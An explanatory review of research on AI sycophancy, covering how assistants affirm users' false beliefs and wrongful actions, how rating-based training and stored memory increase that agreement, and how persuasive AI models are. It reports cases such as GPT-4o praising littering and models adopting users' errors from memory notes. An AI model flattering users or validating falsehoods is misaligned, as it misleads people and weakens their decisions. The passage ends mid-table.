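# How personalized affirmation from AI affects people's confidence in false beliefs

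## What is personalized affirmation, and how is a change in confidence measured?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini often agree with users' opinions, compliment their plans, or find reasons for views they already hold. These are examples of affirmation, which means telling users they are right, reasonable or admirable, whether or not they deserve it. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users more than the facts warrant. When Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues surveyed 106 researchers for *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (2026), 88.7% agreed that the main cause of sycophancy is training on human preferences, in which people rate replies and models learn to produce what people rate highly.

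ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, according to *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), and people ask such assistants medical, legal and financial questions. The worry is that frequent agreement from assistants makes people more confident in false beliefs.

In an invented example, a user in a hot kitchen tells an assistant that she is good with practical things and thinks leaving the fridge door open will cool the room. She asks how long to leave it open. The assistant replies, "Yes, that will work, and you clearly have a practical mind. A fridge makes cold air all day, and you'll feel the difference as soon as you open the door. Try an hour in mid-afternoon." The kitchen would actually end up warmer, because a fridge moves heat from its inside to the coils at its back, and its motor adds more heat.

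That short reply does four things. It agrees with the claim ("that will work"). It praises the person ("a practical mind"). It accepts the framing by answering "how long" without questioning whether the idea works. It also gives only supporting evidence, mentioning the cold air in front of an open fridge but not the hot coils.

Any of the four can occur without the others. For example, an assistant could decline to say whether the plan will work and still list three reasons in its favor. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and classified the behaviors each counted as sycophancy by whether the reply concerned the user's position or the user as a person, and whether it was open or relied on subtler means such as framing, omission and tone. Forty-four of the papers covered open agreement with a checkable error, while only 16 covered subtly favoring an opinion through framing, hedging or selective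 evidence. Yet the surveyed experts rated subtly favoring a user's position about as sycophantic as open agreement (1.20 against 1.13 on a scale from −3 to +3). Subtle favoring is harder for a user to notice because every sentence in the reply may be true.

Agreement and praise are also separable inside the models. Vennemeyer and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, found that they could increase or decrease either one without changing the other.

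### Factual and social sycophancy

The fridge reply is an example of factual sycophancy, which means agreeing with a wrong claim that someone could check. Vennemeyer and colleagues define this formally. If c is the user's claim, y the model's answer and y* the true answer, then genuine agreement is y = c = y* and sycophantic agreement is y = c ≠ y*. They add that the answer should contradict what the model would otherwise have produced, so an assistant that is simply mistaken about the physics of fridges is not being sycophantic. The distinction may matter little for the user's confidence, since she reads the same "yes" either way.

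Social sycophancy is affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, often where there is no claim to check. A model can affirm a user even while contradicting their literal statement. In an example from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers "You did what's right for you".

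*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) counts politeness, warmth, genuine agreement and appropriate empathy as sycophancy only when they compromise independent judgment or replace needed correction.

### Personal content and warm tone

Personalization means fitting a reply to what the assistant knows about the user from the conversation, stored memory or a profile. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, list personality traits, preferences and conversation history as the information used. Suppose the assistant had kept a note that the woman with the fridge is an electrician in a top-floor flat. It might tell her, "Top-floor flats hold their heat, so it's well worth doing in your case, and you know your way around an appliance." That reply is personalized in content, because neither the reason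 nor the compliment would suit another user. Adding an exclamation mark and "I totally get how sticky it is!" would change only the tone.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues varied tone and affirmation separately in a study of 804 people. Participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel and read a prewritten reply that either did or did not affirm them, in a style that was either warm and human-like or neutral and machine-like. The affirmation was therefore tailored more to the imagined situation than to the reader. Live-chat experiments come closer to personalization because the model responds to what the participant has just typed, but one conversation gives it much less information about the person than months of stored memory would.

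### Confidence, extremity and calibration

Confidence, or certainty, is how sure a person is that a belief is correct. Psychologists usually ask about it separately from the belief. In *Resistance strategies and attitude certainty in persuasion*, Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer (2023) had students rate a policy from 1 ("do not approve") to 9 ("very much approve"), and then asked, again from 1 to 9, how certain they were that their view was "the correct attitude to have".

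Extremity is the distance between an opinion and the neutral point of its scale. On that 9-point scale, 5 is neutral, so a rating of 9 has an extremity of four points. Extremity differs from certainty, since someone can be quite certain that the truth is in the middle or pick 9 while admitting they have hardly thought about it. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* lists the two separately among eleven predictors of attitude strength.

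Blankenship, Kane and Machacek (2022), in *Values and attitude certainty*, divide certainty into clarity, the sense of knowing what one's own view is, and correctness, the sense that the view is right. Earlier work that they summarize found that stating an opinion repeatedly increases clarity but not correctness, while agreement from others mostly increases correctness. In a conversation with a validating chatbot, the user both states her opinion repeatedly and receives agreement. A study that asks only one general question about certainty cannot separate clarity from correctness, and the sense of correctness is the main concern when the belief is false.

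Accuracy is whether the belief is true, and calibration is how closely people's confidence matches how often they are right. Confidence can change while accuracy stays the same. For example, the woman with the fridge judges ten household claims as true or false. She is 70% sure of each answer and gets seven right, so her calibration is perfect. She then discusses all ten with an assistant that agrees with whatever she chose. Her answers don't change, so seven are still right, but she is now 90% sure of each.

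Overconfidence, in the usual scoring, is mean confidence minus the proportion correct. Hers has gone from 0 to 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2. There is also a calibration score, which *The role of ANS acuity and numeracy* gives as

C = (1/N) Σ nₜ(xₜ − cₜ)²

where the judgments fall into groups by stated confidence, nₜ is the number of judgments in group t, xₜ is the confidence in that group, cₜ is the share of them that were correct, and N is the total. Perfect calibration gives 0. Hers has risen from 0 to (0.9 − 0.7)² = 0.04. On seven of the ten claims the extra confidence did no harm. The damage is in the other three, the fridge among them, so a study that reports only average confidence will miss it.

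Some studies measure belief and confidence with a single number. When researchers ask participants for the probability, from 0 to 100, that a statement is true, a move from 60 to 80 is a change in both.

### Units

The simplest way to report an effect is in scale points. In an experiment by Blankenship, Machacek and Standefer, students who favored drug testing for welfare recipients read a message against it, and some then received made-up feedback that their own thoughts had refuted it very well. Among those who got this feedback, students whom the researchers had told to expect strong arguments ended up more certain of their view than students who expected weak ones, at 7.01 against 6.12 on a 9-point scale, a difference of 0.89 points. Their attitudes, at 6.62 and 6.20, did not differ significantly, so certainty shifted without a clear shift in opinion.

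A difference in scale points is hard to interpret without knowing how much people ordinarily differ. The standard deviation measures that spread, and Cohen's d divides the difference between two group means by it. Here the standard deviation was about 1.68, so d = 0.89 / 1.68 = 0.53, or roughly half a standard deviation. If the students had varied more, with a standard deviation of 3, the same 0.89-point difference would have given a d of only 0.30. Standardizing also lets researchers average across different kinds of outcomes, which Conlon and Schwardmann needed to do because their 30 decision tasks range from dividing money to forecasting the stock market.

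By convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, warns that these labels are arbitrary and recommends comparing an effect with others in the same field. d is more intuitive when converted to the chance that a random person from one group scores higher than a random person from the other. For normally distributed scores, this chance is Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A d of 0.53 gives about 65%, where 50% would mean no difference.

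A rise from 40% to 50% is an increase of ten percentage points but a relative increase of 25%, and authors do not always say which they mean. Cheng, Lee and colleagues write that on general advice questions AI models endorsed users' actions 48% more than humans did, and the human rate was 39%. The models' rate would be about 58% if the increase is relative, or 87% if it is in percentage points. They almost certainly mean percentage points, because they label each result with its difference from the human baseline, and for one of their datasets that baseline is zero, which would make a relative increase undefined.

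### Comparison groups

The measured effect of affirmation can vary a good deal depending on the baseline a study uses. Suppose people who have talked with a validating chatbot are on average 70% sure of a false claim. The invented figures below show how large the effect looks against four baselines.

| Comparison group | Its confidence | Difference | What the difference measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
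| No chat at all | 60% | 10 points | Whether people end up surer than they would have been without AI |
| Neutral chat on an unrelated subject | 61% | 9 points | The same, minus any general effect of chatting with an AI |
| Default assistant, with no added instructions | 65% | 5 points | What extra validation adds to the ordinary product |
| Disagreeing chatbot | 50% | 20 points | The distance between two opposite treatments |

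The last row gives the most impressive number but is the easiest to misread, because half of the 20 points comes from the disagreeing chatbot, which made its users less sure than people who talked to nobody. The experiments of Cheng, Lee and colleagues can't separate the effect of affirmation from the effect of disagreement, because every participant received either an affirming or a non-affirming reply. In the imagined quarrels, the non-affirming reply took the view of a human majority that had already judged the person to be in the wrong. Conlon and Schwardmann object that such a design cannot show how people who use AI differ from people who decide alone. Their own experiment, with 1,500 participants, compared a no-chat control, a baseline assistant and a more sycophantic one.

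Using a default assistant as the baseline has a different problem, because it already affirms users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared two sycophantic versions of a model with an accuracy-focused version and with the same model uninstructed, which agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark. If a sycophantic version affects people no more than the default does, affirmation may be harmless, or the default may already affirm enough to produce most of the effect.

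Researchers use "neutral" for two quite different designs. In the first experiment of *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025), validating, disagreeing and uninstructed chatbots discussed gun control, while a control chatbot talked about owning dogs and cats, according to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026). The pet conversation controls for the effects of chatting and of answering the same questions twice, but not for the effect of spending ten minutes thinking about guns. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a neutral AI that discussed the participant's own subject and offered several perspectives without taking a side, and gave all its chatbots identical instructions on tone. This design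 isolates affirmation better, but a balanced discussion may itself change people's views.

Medical researchers have long known that a treatment's measured effect can depend on what it is compared with. *Group-Based Interventions for Posttraumatic Stress Disorder* reports that group treatment had a pooled effect of 0.89 standard deviations compared with waiting lists or minimal attention, 0.28 compared with usual care, and −0.12 compared with an active alternative. Only the first effect was statistically significant.

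### False beliefs and contested opinions

Many experiments on chatbots and confidence use questions to which no answer is simply false. Rathje and colleagues used gun control, abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. Naveed and Fain asked about content moderation, the four-day workweek and single-use plastics. Cheng, Lee and colleagues used personal quarrels. An online community had voted on who was at fault in some of them, but such a vote is a collective judgment rather than a fact. Conlon and Schwardmann's study is a partial exception, since some of its 30 tasks have an objectively correct answer, while the others depend on the participant's own preferences.

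On a contested question, researchers can measure how extreme and how certain people's views are, but not whether their certainty is well calibrated, because there is no agreed correct answer for judging accuracy. A person who becomes surer about gun control has not necessarily become more wrong. Rathje and colleagues do refer to overconfidence, which they assessed by also asking people to rate themselves against the average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Such ratings can show that a group as a whole overrates itself, but not which members are mistaken, and they concern people's views of themselves rather than the political topic discussed.

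Applying results about opinions to false beliefs therefore requires assuming that affirmation affects both in the same way. Its effect on false beliefs could be smaller, because experience sometimes corrects a factual error, as when the kitchen gets hotter, and nothing comparable happens to a view on abortion. The effect could also be larger, because people may defer to an assistant more readily about physics than about their own values.

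## How often do assistants affirm false beliefs, and does knowing the user make it worse?

How often assistants affirm people who are wrong depends a lot on the kind of mistake. Assistants usually contradict plain factual errors, but the models tested in 2025 sided about half the time with people whose behavior others had judged to be wrong. Stored memories about the user tend to increase both kinds of affirmation, though not in every model.

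### How training on ratings can reward agreement

Developers first train a language model to predict text and then adjust it using human ratings. Usually, the model writes two replies to the same message and a rater picks the one they prefer. Developers train a separate reward model on many such choices to predict which reply a rater will pick. The reward model gives each reply a score r, and the predicted probability that a rater prefers reply A to reply B is σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). Developers then adjust the language model so that its replies get higher scores, with a penalty for changing too much from the original model.

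Training can amplify a small bias among raters, even if nobody asks for flattery. Suppose that when two replies differ only in whether they agree with the user, raters choose the agreeing one 55% of the time. The reward model then learns a score difference of ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. If β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the original model, the policy that scores highest after the penalty multiplies the original odds of agreeing by e^(0.20/β). With β = 0.1, the odds rise about 7.4-fold, so an assistant that used to agree half the time now agrees 88% of the time. These numbers are invented, and real replies differ in many ways at once. Raters also can't penalize an error they don't notice or a false belief they share.

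According to Tran's summary in *Not One Belief* (2026), *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy across production assistants and traced it partly to human preference judgments that reward agreement. Those judgments are probably not the whole cause, since Perez and colleagues had found that sycophancy also grew with model size. The preference for agreement also appeared in experiments by Cheng and colleagues, where participants rated affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than replies that told them they were wrong.

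In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, three days after releasing it because it flattered users so heavily. The company later explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The withdrawal removed an extreme case, but GPT-4o already tended to affirm users before the update. Cheng and colleagues tested a version from November 2024, and it affirmed the user in 91% of the advice replies that took a clear side. The later GPT-5 also did so in 91%.

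### Affirming people whom others judge to be wrong

Those two figures come from a prevalence study that Cheng and colleagues ran before their experiments on people. They sent 11,587 queries to 11 models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Gemini 1.5 Flash, and seven models with downloadable weights from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The tests ran from March to August 2025, and all of these models now have successors.

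The queries came in three sets. The first was 3,027 requests for personal advice that a Reddit user or professional columnist had already answered. The second was 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault. In all of these posts, the verdict went against the writer. The third was 6,560 single sentences, taken from an advice forum, in which people described doing or planning something potentially harmful, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

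| Queries | Number | Humans affirmed | Models affirmed, on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requests for personal advice | 3,027 | 39% | 87% |
| Reddit posts whose writer readers judged wrong | 2,000 | 0%, by selection | 51% |
| Statements of problematic actions | 6,560 | No human answers | 47% |

In one of the Reddit posts, the writer's group found no bins in a park and left their trash bags hanging from a tree branch. A human reader replied that visitors are expected to take their trash home from parks without bins. GPT-4o's response described the intention to clean up as "commendable".

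Cheng and colleagues summarize these results as AI affirming users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Like their 48% for the advice questions, this is a difference in percentage points. By their counts, the 11 models' affirmation rates on those questions range from 77.2% to 94.3% and average 87.4%, which is 48 points above the human rate and about 2.2 times as high. The 49 appears to be the average of the results for the three sets (48, 51 and 47). If so, it isn't strictly a comparison with humans, because one set, the statements of problematic actions, had no human answers.

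The advice figures also leave out most of the replies. GPT-4o classified each reply as explicit affirmation, explicit disapproval, implicit affirmation or neutral. The researchers counted only the explicit replies, because human annotators could not reliably tell implicit affirmation from neutrality. On the advice questions, this excluded between 57% and 86% of each model's replies and 68% of the human ones. As a share of all replies, models explicitly affirmed the user about twice as often as humans did (about 25% against 12%), but the larger difference was in explicit disapproval, which appeared in 3% of model replies and 19% of human ones.

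The 51% rate on Reddit posts can't show by itself that models favored the writer. Models had to choose between two verdicts, and choosing at random would have cleared half of the writers. The rate does show that models often missed wrongdoing that human readers saw. The advice questions are better evidence of favoring the writer because models could say anything in response. When the researchers let models answer the Reddit posts freely, the rate was 56%.

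Models differed most on the problematic actions. Counting only replies that took a side, Qwen2.5-7B affirmed the action in 22%, Gemini in 25% and Claude in 29%, while GPT-4o did so in 67% and DeepSeek-V3 in 71%. GPT-5 did so in 57%, but only 8% of its replies took a clear side.

### Resisting plain falsehoods

Models do much better when a claim is simply false. Seven models given a repeated false statement affirmed it in only 0.08% to 12.3% of their replies.

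Some models correct people who did not ask for it. Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, gave ten open-weight models statements of the form "I believe that X" and then asked, "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is always yes, because the question is about what the user thinks, but the models were 28 percentage points less accurate when X was false. They often went wrong by checking whether X was true. This was their main approach in 43% of a sample of their reasoning, and when X was false, it led to the right answer only 25% of the time, compared with 76% for other kinds of reasoning.

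The models could do the task but often fact-checked the claim instead. When Nguyen and Salim told them not to fact-check, accuracy on false claims with phrases such as "I believe" and "I think" rose from 48% to 81%. In the five largest models, accuracy on false claims fell by 18 to 48 points when the user claimed to be 100% confident, so stated certainty made these models more likely to override a false belief. The ten models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, and closed models may behave differently.

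Assistants resist false claims less when the question is more obscure and the user proposes a specific answer. Tran asked open-weight models short trivia questions and varied the user's next message. When the user named a plausible wrong answer, the models changed many correct answers to wrong ones. Asking again or agreeing changed almost nothing, and a bare "I think that's wrong" made the answers less stable without shifting them in a consistent direction. The proposed answer affected the models much more than the user's approval or displeasure did. Most of these models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and know less trivia than the leading assistants.

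The high rates of affirmation in quarrels and the low rates on plain falsehoods can both be right. A model's training data may contradict a common misconception many times, and raters can look up the answer, so training can reward a correction. When a user describes a quarrel over leaving a sibling off a party list, the model has only the user's side of the story. Raters can't look up whether the user was wrong, so they find no factual error to mark down in an affirming reply.

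That explanation is partly conjecture, but a comparison within one model supports it. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user express a mistaken view in a conversation, then asked GPT-5.2 a related multiple-choice question. Among questions it answered correctly without the conversation, the model switched to the user's error on 1.1% of the science and medical questions and 5.7% of the moral ones. The moral questions also had widely accepted answers, because they came from a collection that excluded controversial norms.

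So a leading assistant would probably correct the woman who thinks an open fridge will cool her kitchen. It would be more likely to say yes if she asked whether she was right to snap at a flatmate who shut the door.

### Conversation history and memory profiles

ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can all keep information about a user from one conversation to the next. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that such systems usually store short statements about the user and insert them as text at the start of a new conversation. A statement such as "the user is vegetarian" then comes before the user's question. This improves recipe suggestions, but the systems insert stored opinions in the same way.

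Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied the effect with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students at American colleges asked a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini whatever they would normally ask an AI, sending an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten everyday conflicts adapted from Reddit posts. Readers had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversation history, or with a memory profile that the researchers had distilled from that history. A reply counted as sycophantic only if it did not even suggest that the user had done something wrong.

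| Model | Sycophantic replies with no context | Change with conversation history | Change with memory profile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

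Jain and colleagues report these changes as percentages, but they are percentage points, because they come from a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome. Gemini's rate with a memory profile was therefore about 75%, two and a half times its rate without one.

It is less clear that the models agreed more because they had information about the user. Jain and colleagues also gave them unrelated conversations of the same length, with no information about any student, and agreement still rose by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama. For two of the models, students rated how well the model had guessed their personality, and better guesses did not go with more agreement. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalize, which the conversation histories lacked. The researchers suspect that this instruction mattered more than the facts about the student, but their design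 can't separate the two.

Knowledge of the user did matter for a subtler kind of sycophancy, in which a model's explanations mirror the user's political views. Jain and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini explain ten political topics, with and without a student's history, and the students rated from 1 to 4 how closely each explanation matched their views. History alone made no significant difference. But when the model had inferred a student's politics very accurately, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point higher than when it had inferred nothing. This resembles the selective framing that Ye and colleagues found to be less studied than open agreement.

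The study was small, and Jain and colleagues created its memory profiles themselves. They could not directly test the memory features of consumer products because developers do not offer those features through the interface researchers use.

### When memory stores the false belief itself

The students' profiles were general and mostly unrelated to the conflicts in the test. But memory can also include a mistake that a later question is about. Bensal and colleagues at the AI company Writer tested this case in March 2026 with 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral ones. They compared ordinary conversation history with three commercial memory systems, Mem0, MemOS and Zep, which reduce a conversation to a few short notes.

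When the notes replaced the history, GPT-5.2 adopted the user's error in 2.6% to 3.7% of science and medical questions, up from 1.1%. On moral questions, the rate rose from 5.7% to between 18% and 41%, depending on the memory system. On the same questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.6% with history to 40.2% with Mem0, and Kimi K2.5 reached 69.8%. All five models tested became more sycophantic with memory.

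Notes about a conversation have more influence than the conversation itself, and Bensal and colleagues argue that this is because the notes keep what the user said and lose the assistant's objections. They tested this by varying whether the assistant had supported or criticized the user's mistake in the original chat. With Mem0, the later error rate on moral questions was nearly the same after support (43.7%) as after criticism (42.1%). With Zep, whose notes seem to retain some of the assistant's position, criticism lowered the rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. If the user conceded the point, Mem0's rate fell to 6.9%. Replacing the notes with a summary of about the same length that recorded both speakers cut the rate from 41.0% to 12.8%, which means that much of the problem came from what the system saved.

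This matters for people who keep their belief after being corrected. Suppose the woman with the fridge hears that her plan won't work and ends the chat unconvinced. A memory system may save only that she cools her kitchen by opening the fridge. When she asks weeks later how to get through a heatwave, the assistant reads her belief as background information, without its earlier correction.

Stored beliefs can also help. When the simulated user had been right and the model had initially been wrong, information from the earlier conversation led the model to the correct answer in 72% to 87% of the moral questions and 38% to 43% of the science ones. Bensal and colleagues found that memory strongly shifts the model toward the user's view, whether the user is right or wrong.

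These results do not necessarily conflict with those of Jain and colleagues, who found no change in GPT 5.1. The likely explanation is that the notes given to GPT-5.2 usually contained an opinion about the conflict that the model could adopt, while the general student profile given to GPT 5.1 did not. This remains uncertain because the two studies also used different models and measures.

On factual questions, weaker models are much more vulnerable than GPT-5.2. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven memory systems with two open-weight models. The stored memories were ordinary remarks that pointed to a wrong answer, such as a user recalling from school that the Great Wall is visible from space. With memory, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the answer the misleading remark pointed to 32–43% of the time, up from 18.7% without memory, and Qwen3-8B did so 44–65% of the time, up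 from 27%. Accuracy also fell, in DeepSeek's case from 74% to 56–63%.

Here the full conversation was almost as harmful as the notes, raising DeepSeek's rate to 32.7%, about the same as with the best memory systems. So the large advantage of history over notes that Bensal and colleagues found may not hold for every model or every kind of question. When Xiang and colleagues then asked DeepSeek "Are you sure?", its accuracy fell further on average across the benchmark's tasks.

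Pulipaka and colleagues report the highest figures. They gave 18 models stored memories of a user's beliefs, then asked questions that called for a neutral answer. The median failure rate was 97%. GPT-5.2 had the lowest rate, at 59%, while Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 87.5% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro failed in all of them. The models failed substantially less often without the memories.

The researchers searched for combinations of memory and question that made models fail, so these rates don't estimate how often memory misleads an assistant in daily use. They also gave each model three attempts at every case and counted the case as a failure if any reply was bad. If a single reply fails with probability p, at least one of three independent replies fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. GPT-5.2's 59% could therefore mean that as few as 26% of single replies failed, and the median of 97% could mean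 as few as 69%. Even a 26% failure rate on cases chosen to be difficult suggests that the best model tested still had the problem.

These studies all measured what models said rather than what users came to believe. They also leave out the newest assistants, as the most recent closed models they tested are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Developers can change a memory system without changing the model behind it, so even the results for these models may become outdated.

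### Training for warmth

Training an assistant to be warm can also make it more agreeable, even if it knows nothing about the user. Such training can change which claims the assistant makes, whereas adding friendly wording to a fixed message changes only the tone. Cheng and colleagues found that friendly wording alone did not make participants feel more in the right.

In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic...*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) trained five models to give warmer replies and compared each with its original version. The warm versions' error rates were 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks that included factual questions, medical advice and conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to validate a user's false belief, especially when the user sounded sad. The models' scores on standard benchmarks barely changed, so a developer who checked only those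 would have missed the difference.

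## How persuasive are AI models, and does tailoring the message to the person help?

An AI model instructed to persuade can shift people's opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale in one conversation. In the largest experiments, giving the model information about the person added less than half a point. The number of factual claims in the conversation mattered much more, and false claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones.

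### Tailoring before chatbots

Health services tailored messages by computer long before chatbots existed. A program used a person's answers to a questionnaire to assemble a letter, phone message or web page. Suppose a clinic wants a woman to book a mammogram. The simplest tailoring is to put her name at the top of the letter. The clinic could also use her behavior, by mentioning that her last scan was four years ago, or her personality, by offering her peace of mind if she tends to worry. Or it could appeal to her motives. If she wrote that she wants to see her grandchildren grow up, the clinic could give that as the reason to go.

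Tailored messages work slightly better than standard ones. *Addressing Cancer Screening Disparities in Little Haiti, Miami, USA* describes a 2010 meta-analysis by Krebs, Prochaska and Rossi, which pooled 88 studies of computer-tailored health messages with 106,243 participants. Among women who got tailored messages, 56% kept up regular mammograms, compared with 50% in the comparison groups. That difference is equivalent to a Cohen's d of about 0.13, which is below the conventional "small" effect of 0.2.

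Noar and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about printed materials in 2007. According to *A Scoping Review of Tailored Self-management Interventions*, they found that tailored print changed healthy adults' behavior slightly more than the control conditions did. The benefit depended on how much material people received, how the researchers tailored it, who the people were and what the comparison group got. Trials like these show that a tailored program worked, but they reveal little about which part of the tailoring was responsible.

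Effects of this size are normal for decisions about how to write a message. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 such decisions, such as whether to tell a story or to mention the other side's arguments. The average effect of a decision was typically a correlation of about 0.10 (a d of about 0.2). The option that worked better on average could easily do worse in the next study.

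### Early experiments with language models

Language models have made it easy to write a different message for every reader. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages for people with particular personalities or moral values. In one of their studies, participants rated an iPhone advertisement as more effective when it matched their psychological profile (a regression coefficient of 0.25), but the amount they would pay for the phone hardly changed (0.04, not significant).

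People's ratings of a message often don't match its effects on them. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which chatbots asked for charitable donations using different emotional language or personalities. These differences changed how much people trusted the chatbot and how empathetic it seemed, but did not consistently change how much they gave.

Hackenburg and Margetts also tested personalized messages in 2024, and *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) lists their study among those that found no benefit. In that paper's own two studies of donation appeals, personalized appeals raised more money than generic ones in the second study but not in the first. Appeals personalized for the wrong sort of person consistently did worse than generic ones.

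Comparing well-matched messages only with badly matched ones can overstate the benefit of tailoring, because a bad match can be less persuasive than a generic message. Suppose a generic charity appeal raises £1.00 per person, a well-matched one £1.05 and a badly matched one £0.85. A study that compares only the two personalized appeals will find a difference of 20 pence per person, but switching from generic to well-matched appeals would raise only 5 pence more.

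### How far AI models move opinions

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies that compared models with human persuaders. The average difference in persuasiveness was 0.02 standard deviations, so the models did about as well as people. Results varied a lot between the studies, which tested models ranging from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

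More recent models beat even expert humans at persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it. A control group instead chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical. The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to elite debaters, including four world champions, and most could win large bonuses.

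| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with the control group | How much further AI shifted opinions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

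The AI models therefore moved opinions by about 13 or 14 points. They also affected donations in a further experiment, where participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by about 21 pence over the control group, while talking to professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence.

In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested what makes some models more persuasive than others. They had 19 models argue for assigned positions on 707 political issues in conversations with 76,977 UK adults. On average, a conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model.

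*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Each participant talked with a model that argued for one of the top two candidates, and preferences shifted more than they usually do after video advertisements. The participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect might be different in a real campaign.

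Most of the change in political opinions fades. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of it remained after more than a month. In the 2025 experiments on UK issues, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In their 2026 trial, the AI models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. But these participants talked to the persuaders only in the experiment, and someone who discusses the same subject with an assistant every week may not have time to return to their earlier opinion.

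### What information about the person adds

The best-known evidence for personalization comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), in which 900 people debated social and political questions online for about ten minutes. The researchers assigned each person a side and an opponent, either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

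The main result was that GPT-4 with this information raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2%, compared with a human opponent who didn't have it. The proportional increase in probability is smaller. For example, if 40% of people who debated a human without the information ended at or above a given level of agreement, the odds would be 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. Raising these odds by 81.2% gives 1.21, which corresponds to about 55% of people.

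That comparison can't show what the personal information added, because it also switches from a human opponent to an AI. Comparing GPT-4 with and without the information avoids this problem. The odds were 48.7% higher with the information, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −2.9% to +127.6%, so the experiment could not rule out that personalization had no effect. The original article reported the difference as significant (P = 0.04). Salvi and his coauthors corrected a calculation error in an *Author Correction* (2026), changing the P value to 0.07 and withdrawing the conclusion that personalized GPT-4 outperformed the plain version. Human debaters with the same information did no better than those without it.

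In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues measured the effect of personalization much more precisely, in experiments on UK political issues. They tested three methods. In the first, they put the participant's opinion and written reasons for it into the model's instructions. In the second, they trained models on earlier conversations together with participants' opinions and nine other facts about them, such as age and party. In the third, a separate reward model used the same information to pick the most persuasive reply from a set of candidates. On average, these methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64), and none added more than one point. Other changes to the models had larger effects.

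| Change to the model | Extra shift in opinion |
| --- | --- |
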